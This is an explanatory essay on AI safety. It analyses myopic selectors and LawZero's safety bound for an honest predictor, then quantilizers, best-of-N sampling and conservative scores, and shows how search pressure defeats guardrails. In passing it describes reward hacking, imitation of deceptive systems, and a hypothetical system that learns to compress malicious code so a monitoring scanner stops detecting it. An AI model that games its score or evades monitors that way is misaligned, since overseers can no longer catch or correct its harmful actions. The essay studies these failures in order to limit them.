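A myopic system could try to give the answer that HCH would give. HCH is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. John Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky would say this only moves the long-term reasoning into HCH, which would then be either the dangerous part or, more realistically, too weak to do the job.

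Hubinger agreed that the system would have to reason about distant effects, but said that myopia, as he meant it, did not rule this out. He argued that the system would use such reasoning only to choose its present answer, and that its objective would give no weight to what happened afterwards, so it would have no incentive to deceive. Another commenter, dxu, replied that a good enough imitation of something deceptive would also be deceptive. Hubinger accepted this and concluded that people should choose something safe to imitate.

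He also said that a myopic system must not create non-myopic agents. He thought this was fairly easy to prevent, and cited LCDT, a decision theory in which a system assumes that its choices can't influence any agent. Joe Collman doubted that such a system could do much, because it would reason badly about any agent that was part of its own work. A selector that used LCDT to compare landfill controllers would have the same problem.

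Yudkowsky and Hubinger are partly talking about different things. Hubinger is talking about the selector's incentives, and he is right that an explicit selector gains nothing by deceiving people now for a later benefit. Yudkowsky is talking about the foresight that the task requires, and he is also right about the landfill, where something has to predict what a strain will do over 30 years. In the laboratory, the predictor does this and the score turns the prediction into a choice, so the foresight ends up in the design. Whether that is dangerous depends on the task. A better gear needs little foresight about the world, while a program that keeps a landfill running for 30 years, whatever people do, needs a great deal.

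### Misuse of an honest selector

If a user who wants to do harm writes the statement to be scored, the selector will return the design most likely to make it true, as it would for anyone else. Myopia doesn't prevent this, because the long-term aim belongs to the user. Honesty can make it worse, because accurate predictions save the user from wasting effort on designs that don't work. The knowledge that lets a predictor warn people about a harm can also help someone look for designs that cause it.

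Fornasiere and colleagues accept that Scientist AI could be misused and say that access to it will need to be restricted and regulated. They still think a safe public version is feasible, perhaps with only two safeguards. Users could ask only about facts, not about what an agent would do, such as what steps an expert chemist would take to make a drug. A guardrail would also filter out dangerous answers.

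Those rules suit a person who types one question at a time. A selector queries the predictor about a million candidates, and each query may look harmless unless the filter also takes into account the purpose of the search. But besides a design, a malicious person needs materials, skill, and a way to avoid being caught. A selector of designs doesn't supply these, although one that returned whole plans could help with some of them.

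### LawZero's argument from coordination

LawZero's case for its predictor rests on the idea that catastrophe takes coordination. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of its formal safety paper, a system could cause serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated and sustained way across many separate answers. In the paper itself, Bengio and colleagues divide the argument into three parts:

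1. The harms in question are ones that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. To bring one about, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many queries, or by a very large amount, so that the guardrail let the answers through. Its errors would also have to fit together.
2. Predictors that make such a pattern of errors are rare. This is true even among Predictors with the same overall error, because most ways of being wrong have nothing to do with any one harmful plan.
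3. Training does not seek them out, because it is consequence-invariant.

The theorem then groups all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, a measure of overall error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R.

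Training can move a Predictor from one band to another, but the dangerous share within each band is at most C times R, so the average over all the bands is also at most C times R. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small R might be with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. They suppose that seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgements for each user, and that 1 per cent of Predictors make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They say that the 1 per cent is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example does depend on independence. If all 10,000 errors came from one blind spot, such as a failure to recognise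 a certain kind of distress, the share could be close to 1 per cent.

An appendix to the paper replaces independence with geometry. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow of fixed length, with one direction for each possible query, and calls the Predictor dangerous if too much of the arrow lies in the few directions that matter for the harm. If d is the number of directions, m the number that matter and v the dangerous share of the squared length, then for an arrow that points in a random direction

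P(share ≥ v) ≤ exp[ −(d/2) · ( v · ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) · ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d)) ) ].

With a million queries, 100 that matter and a dangerous share of 1 per cent, the bound is about 10^−7,860. But real errors don't point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity can disappear if the training loss barely penalises the dangerous errors. They also say that nobody can compute R or C in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and search them for dangerous ones, which might show that a claimed value of R is too low but could not by itself prove it right.

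The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agentic scaffolds built around the Predictor. It also assumes that the ideal honest predictor, behind the same guardrail, would be safe over the whole period of use. Bengio and colleagues note that checking each answer doesn't guarantee this, because many acceptable answers could add up to a harmful result.

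### Coordination inside one design

LawZero's premise has some merit. In many of the catastrophes that people fear from AI, opponents notice what is happening and respond, and a system that can't adjust will usually lose to them. If a single protein does damage, people can study it and stop using it. Redwood Research's account of fitness-seekers suggests that taking over through one action would be nearly impossible.

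But a design can contain the coordination. The landfill controller might make thousands of decisions over 30 years, each suited to what has happened so far and all directed at one result. The selector chose all those decisions at once when it chose the program, so the predictor only had to give that program a high rating, not arrange the decisions over thousands of answers. If the 1 per cent from the chatbot example were also the chance that the guardrail wrongly passed this one program, the relevant figure would be 1 per cent, not 10^−20,000.

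A plan for people to follow works similarly, since the people who carry it out supply the coordination. A bacterial strain that spreads may need no coordination, because every copy has the same flaw. Ten thousand copies can therefore do ten thousand times the damage of one.

LawZero could answer that approving a dangerous program would be a very large error, which the first part of its argument covers. That is true if the Predictor gives a far lower probability of harm than the evidence supports. But an honest Predictor may lack the evidence, because nobody has run a program like this one before, and the safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes. This gap matters more for a selector than for a system that answers ordinary questions. Even if honest mistakes are scattered at random among the candidates, a selector that returns the highest of a million scores will tend to pick a candidate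 that the Predictor has overrated.

The selector may cause harm even when the prediction it relies on is correct. In the landfill example, the predictor was right that the hard-to-remove strain would digest more plastic over 30 years, and the harm came from choosing on that number alone.

### Counting predictors and counting designs

The bound concerns how often training produces a dangerous Predictor, but the laboratory also needs to know how often its selector returns a dangerous design. These two rates can be very different. Suppose that one strain in a million is almost impossible to remove, and that these strains score higher than all the others. A random choice would return one of them once in a million times. The highest-scoring of three million random strains would be one of them about 95 per cent of the time, even if the predictor were perfectly honest.

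Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor by the harm that follows from releasing its guarded answers. In principle, this could include harm from a design that a selector chose using those answers, which would extend the theorem to the selector's choices. The extension depends on the assumption that the ideal honest predictor is safe behind its guardrail, and for a laboratory that searches a million candidates, that assumption needs proof. Without it, hard search on honest answers could lead to harm, in which case the honest predictor would itself count as dangerous, as would nearly every Predictor close to it. R would then be close to 1, and the bound would be almost uninformative.

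## Ways to limit the search

Even with an honest predictor, the laboratory can end up with a dangerous strain if the selector takes the highest of three million scores. The laboratory can reduce that risk by choosing less strictly from the top of the ranking or by checking designs before using them. Both methods work at any discount factor, but with either one the laboratory misses some of what the search could have found.

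### Quantilizers

A quantilizer returns a random design from near the top of the ranking instead of the one at the very top. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The laboratory first needs a trusted distribution, a way of generating designs that it already considers safe, such as the proteins its biologists would propose. The quantilizer draws a million designs from this distribution, ranks them by score and returns one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it chooses among the best 10,000.

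Write B(d) for the probability that the trusted distribution produces design d, and P(d) for the probability that the quantilizer returns it. Designs outside the top fraction have P(d) = 0. Those inside it have a combined probability of q under B, so dividing each by q makes their probabilities add up to 1. No design can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

P(d) ≤ B(d) / q.

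Now let h(d) be the harm that design d would cause, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(d) and adding up over all designs gives

E_P[h] ≤ E_B[h] / q.

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of a design drawn from the trusted distribution. Suppose one in a million of the biologists' designs would cause a serious accident. The quantilizer returns such a design at most once in 10,000 times, even if the score ranks all of these designs at the top. With the same ranking, a selector that took the highest-scoring of a million draws would return one about 63 per cent of the time.

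The bound depends on how safe the baseline is. If 1 per cent of the biologists' designs are dangerous and these score highest, the quantilizer returns a dangerous design every time. A baseline that nobody has checked, such as a newly trained generator, gives no useful bound.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on each design's probability gets a higher average score. Returning the best of 100 random designs meets the same limit, because each draw adds at most B(d) to the chance of returning d. If scores follow the standard normal distribution, the best of 100 averages 2.51, while the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 1 per cent, averages 2.67. The best of a million averages 4.86, almost twice the quantilizer's average.

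MIRI warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, partly because the limits on how much they can raise a design's probability multiply across rounds. If a disaster requires three particular designs in successive rounds, using a 0.01-quantilizer in each round can make that sequence 100³, or a million, times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Another worry is that a system satisfied with a good result might build a maximiser to get one. A q-quantilizer offers some protection, because it returns such a program at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does.

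The bound covers only harm. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) asked when a quantilizer also guarantees good performance overall, if people know only that the value missing from the score is acceptable on average under the baseline. The guarantee holds if the missing value has an upper limit. Suppose the missing value is +1,000 for half of the biologists' designs and −1,000 for the other half. The average is zero, so the baseline looks harmless, but if the score favours the second half, the quantilizer returns only designs worth −1,000. When the missing value has no limit in either direction, only copying the baseline has any guarantee.

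Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing as the baseline. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. A system trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings only in the hopping task, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including video pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee.

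*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a similar rule for a robot whose reward reads too high in a few places. The robot explores, then picks at random among all the places where the reading is above a cut-off. If 100 places in a million give false readings and good places are plentiful, a suitable cut-off limits the loss to

1 − (1 − √(100 / 1,000,000))² ≈ 2 per cent

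of the highest possible reward. The result depends on good places far outnumbering false ones. A laboratory looking for a very rare protein may have the opposite problem, with more overrated proteins than excellent ones near the top.

### Fewer candidates

The laboratory could instead keep taking the maximum but compare fewer designs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how many candidates are best when the score is imperfect. Let ε be the typical error in the score for a random design. Let C be the coverage coefficient, which measures how rarely the generator produces the good designs that people hope to find. If one in ten of its designs is good, C is 10. For scores between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the best of N falls short of the good designs by at most about

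C/N + ε·√N.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger search is more likely to include a good design, but the second term grows because rare, large errors are more likely to determine which design is picked. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at 100 candidates.

| Candidates | Loss from missing good designs | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
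| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Since scores only run from 0 to 1, the bound in the first and last rows guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some problems the loss does grow with the square root of N, as the second term implies. The best number is hard to choose in practice because it depends on C and ε, which the laboratory rarely knows and which can change from one question to the next.

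### Sampling by score

The number of candidates does two jobs in that method, since it sets both how much the laboratory looks at and how strictly it chooses. Huang and colleagues separate the two by choosing at random, with probabilities

P(d) = B(d) · max(0, (s(d) − λ) / β),

where s(d) is the score. Designs that score below the cut-off λ have no chance, and above it the chance rises in proportion to the excess. The program sets λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The setting β controls how widely they spread. If scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is not negative, no design becomes more than 1/β times as likely as under the baseline, so the quantilizer's argument about harm applies here too, with β in place of q.

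With a well-chosen β and enough candidates, the shortfall is at most about ε·√C, and adding more candidates does not weaken this guarantee. No method can guarantee much better. In the example, this bound is about 0.03, again leaving out constants, compared with 0.20 for the best of 100. In tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew when taking the maximum, but it did not fall with the new method. The laboratory still has to choose β, and the best value again depends on C and ε.

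Generative flow networks are neural networks that learn to produce each design with a probability proportional to its score, without first listing the candidates. Like LawZero's experiment generator, they favor high-scoring designs only weakly, so they can miss a rare good design when mediocre ones are common.

Lowering the temperature makes a sampler favour high-scoring designs more strongly. If each design gets the weight e^(s/β), where s is its score and β is the temperature, then at β = 0.05 a design that scores 1 has about 485 million times the weight of one that scores 0, and the sampler is close to a maximiser. People can therefore infer little about a system's safety from the fact that it is a sampler unless they also know the temperature. Huang and colleagues add that exponential weights can miss their guarantee whatever the value of β.

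*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. With 75 candidates for each choice, it compares taking the top-scoring candidate with spreading the probability over several high-scoring ones, and calls the second method a modest mitigation. No single setting was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

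### Conservative scores

A conservative score subtracts a penalty from designs unlike those in the predictor's training data. In the earlier example, the search followed the fitted line 8x + 0.67 far outside the data, to a protein with a grip of x = 10 and a true speed of zero. Suppose the laboratory subtracts k·(x − 2)² whenever x is above 2, where the data end. The highest score is then at x = 2 + 4/k.

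| Penalty strength k | Grip chosen | True speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 17.2 |

The best protein has a speed of 25. A strong penalty keeps the search close to proteins the laboratory already has, while a weak one has no effect.

The unfamiliarity of a real design is harder to measure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measures it for language models' answers by training a small network to reproduce the scoring model's internal activity on typical answers. The network does this badly when an answer is unusual, so its error is used as the penalty.

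Yu and colleagues compared up to 512 answers to each question. On school mathematics problems, selecting by score alone gave the right answer 79.3 per cent of the time with the best number of candidates, but only 71.5 per cent with 512. With the penalty, the figures were 82.6 and 81.1 per cent. One long, wrong answer ranked first out of 1,000 by score alone and 996th with the penalty.

The penalty helped less on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks unlike the problems used to train the small network. With 512 candidates, choosing by the score alone gave the right answer 1.7 per cent of the time, and choosing by the penalised score gave it 11.0 per cent of the time. Choosing the most familiar answer, regardless of score, gave it 22.1 per cent of the time. A penalty can therefore reduce the damage from a bad score and still leave results worse than ignoring the score altogether.

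The penalty also doesn't limit harm the way a quantilizer does. The forum post *when to use quantilization* notes that maximising a score minus a penalty still selects one design, which could contain all the harm that the score leaves out. If the candidates are N draws from a trusted distribution, the limit of N times the baseline harm still applies, but the penalty adds no limit of its own. Familiar designs can also be dangerous, since a strain that closely resembles a well-known one may still digest the landfill's liner.

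Yu and colleagues also consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative, because it holds back all unusual answers, including the good ones. Their own penalty has a similar drawback when the best design is unlike anything in the data.

### Steps that people can judge

Keeping each step small enough for people to judge, as Farquhar and colleagues advise, also limits the search. In protein design, the selector could propose one change at a time to a protein the laboratory already understands, and a biologist would decide whether each change makes sense before the selector proposes another. A chain of 100 amino acids has 100 × 19 = 1,900 possible single changes, so each choice applies at most 11 bits of search pressure, compared with 432 for choosing the whole protein.

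This method has no numerical guarantee. Its advantage is that a harmful design has to pass human review at every step. The total search can still be large (twenty steps of 11 bits come to about 220 bits), so most of the protection comes from the reviews. Twenty changes that each look reasonable could also add up to a protein that no biologist would have approved at the start.

A search that makes one change at a time will miss some good proteins. If two changes help together but each ruins the protein alone, it will reject both. Letting the selector make two changes at once would solve this, but there are about 1.8 million possible pairs, and their combined effect is harder to judge. Reviewers could ask for an explanation of each step, but a persuasive explanation may win approval for a bad change. Farquhar and colleagues warn that asking for explanations can make single-step reward hacking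 more likely.

### What selection does to a guardrail

A guardrail leaves the search as it is and tries to block dangerous results. LawZero's guardrail measures the extra risk from an answer in log-odds. With p₁ for the probability of harm if the Scaffold releases the answer and p₀ for the probability if it doesn't, Bengio and colleagues withhold the answer when

ln( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − ln( p₀ / (1 − p₀) ) ≥ α,

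where α is the threshold. A rise from one in a million to ten in a million counts as 2.3 on this scale, while a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts as only 0.4. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first and allow the second. It is therefore sensitive to rare disasters but can let through a large increase in a risk that is already high.

Withholding an answer is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that it is, and say the threshold needs separate analysis where not answering has its own risks. An agent also needs a safe default action.

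A limit on the risk of each answer doesn't by itself limit the total risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) simulates an agent whose actions can kill it, with a guardrail that rejects any action above a set probability of harm. Even a "cheating" guardrail, which used the true probabilities, allowed many deaths when the threshold was 10 per cent. An agent that takes 20 actions, each with a 9 per cent chance of killing it, has about a 15 per cent chance of surviving. A more cautious guardrail in the same simulations tended to overestimate harm, which makes it safer but can block useful actions.

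Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could divide a total risk budget among the answers, if they can establish how the risks combine. Suppose the log-odds add up, and the developers will accept the odds of harm doubling over a million answers. Each answer then gets a threshold of ln 2 / 1,000,000, or about 0.0000007, which is probably far smaller than the error in any estimate.

Selection creates a further problem. Suppose the laboratory has a million candidates, of which 100 are dangerous, and those 100 have the highest scores. The guardrail blocks no safe designs and misses each dangerous one with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others. On average, one dangerous design gets through. A random pick from the designs that pass is dangerous about once in a million times. But a selector that takes the maximum returns a dangerous design whenever at least one gets through,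 which has a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

| How the laboratory chooses | Chance of danger without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Random pick from the top 1 per cent | 1% | 0.01% |
| Best of 1,000 random candidates | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Best of all million | 100% | 63% |

The guardrail cuts the risk about a hundredfold in the first three rows, but only by about a third in the last. It would have to miss no more than one dangerous design in 10,000 to bring the risk there down to 1 per cent.

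Much of this danger comes from moving on to the next design each time the guardrail blocks one. If the laboratory checked only the top design and ended the round when the guardrail blocked it, the chance of a dangerous result would be 1 per cent. However, 99 per cent of rounds would produce no design, at least until somebody found out why the guardrail kept blocking the top ones.

The figure of 63 per cent assumes that the guardrail's errors are independent. If all 100 dangerous designs instead share one flaw, and the guardrail has a 1 per cent chance of being unable to detect it, the maximum is dangerous only 1 per cent of the time. With ten unrelated flaws and ten designs for each, the figure is 9.6 per cent. For the same average miss rate, correlated errors therefore make a dangerous maximum less likely in a single round. But a guardrail that can't detect a flaw will miss it in every later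 round too.

Shared errors also make a second guardrail less useful. If the second missed 1 per cent of dangerous designs independently of the first, the two together would miss one in 10,000, and the 63 per cent figure would fall to 1 per cent. If it missed exactly the same designs as the first, the figure would stay at 63 per cent.

The worst case is when the guardrail's errors are linked to the score. LawZero uses the same kind of predictor for answers and for estimates of harm, so one error about a protein could both raise its score and lower its estimated harm. If the guardrail missed 5 per cent of the dangerous designs at the top of the ranking, the highest-scoring design that passed would be dangerous 99.4 per cent of the time, even if the guardrail missed only 1 per cent of dangerous designs overall.

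An adaptive search can make this worse. An evolutionary search makes variants of the designs that pass the guardrail, so it can end up concentrating on designs the guardrail misses. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves resistant bacteria to multiply. They imagine a system trained to make money that starts emailing malicious software. A scanner catches it, but if developers use the scanner's result as a training signal, the system may learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer detects it. The laboratory can avoid some of this by keeping the guardrail's results out of the search and screening only the final candidates, although the calculation above still applies to those.

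### Discoveries in the tail

The best discoveries may be as rare and extreme as the worst accidents, so limiting the search can make a laboratory miss them. The inequality that limits a quantilizer's risk depends only on how rare a design is, so it limits the chance of a breakthrough as much as that of an equally rare disaster. If one protein in a million from the trusted distribution is a breakthrough, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning one on each try. At that maximum rate, the laboratory would have to make and test about 6,900 proteins for an even chance of finding one. If breakthroughs scored highest, picking the highest-scoring of a million samples would find one 63 per cent of the time in one round.

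The size of the loss depends on the errors in the score. If true values and errors both follow the standard normal distribution, the highest-scoring of a million proteins has an average true value of 3.44, compared with 1.88 for a random pick from the top 1 per cent. Kwa and colleagues simulated searches with up to 65,536 candidates. When errors followed the Lévy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, the top-scoring candidate's true value never rose significantly above zero. A laboratory with errors like those loses nothing by limiting its search, because its highest scores come from large errors. A laboratory usually has to test some of its top designs to find out which kind of errors it has.

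Working in rounds can recover some of the loss. The laboratory can test the proteins that a quantilizer returns, add the safe and useful ones to the trusted distribution, and search again. After several rounds, it may find proteins that its biologists would almost never have proposed at the start. The limits still multiply from round to round, but each baseline is based on new tests. This takes time, and it fails if the tests miss slow damage, such as a strain that starts to digest the liner only after its trial ends.

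Human review can in principle separate good extremes from bad ones, but only where people understand the difference, so it would also rule out surprises like AlphaGo's Move 37. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad surprise could do. Searching hard makes sense where a failure wastes only one test, or where anyone can check the result exactly. There is a much stronger reason to accept a less impressive design when the alternative is a strain that reproduces in a landfill, because it may be impossible to remove.
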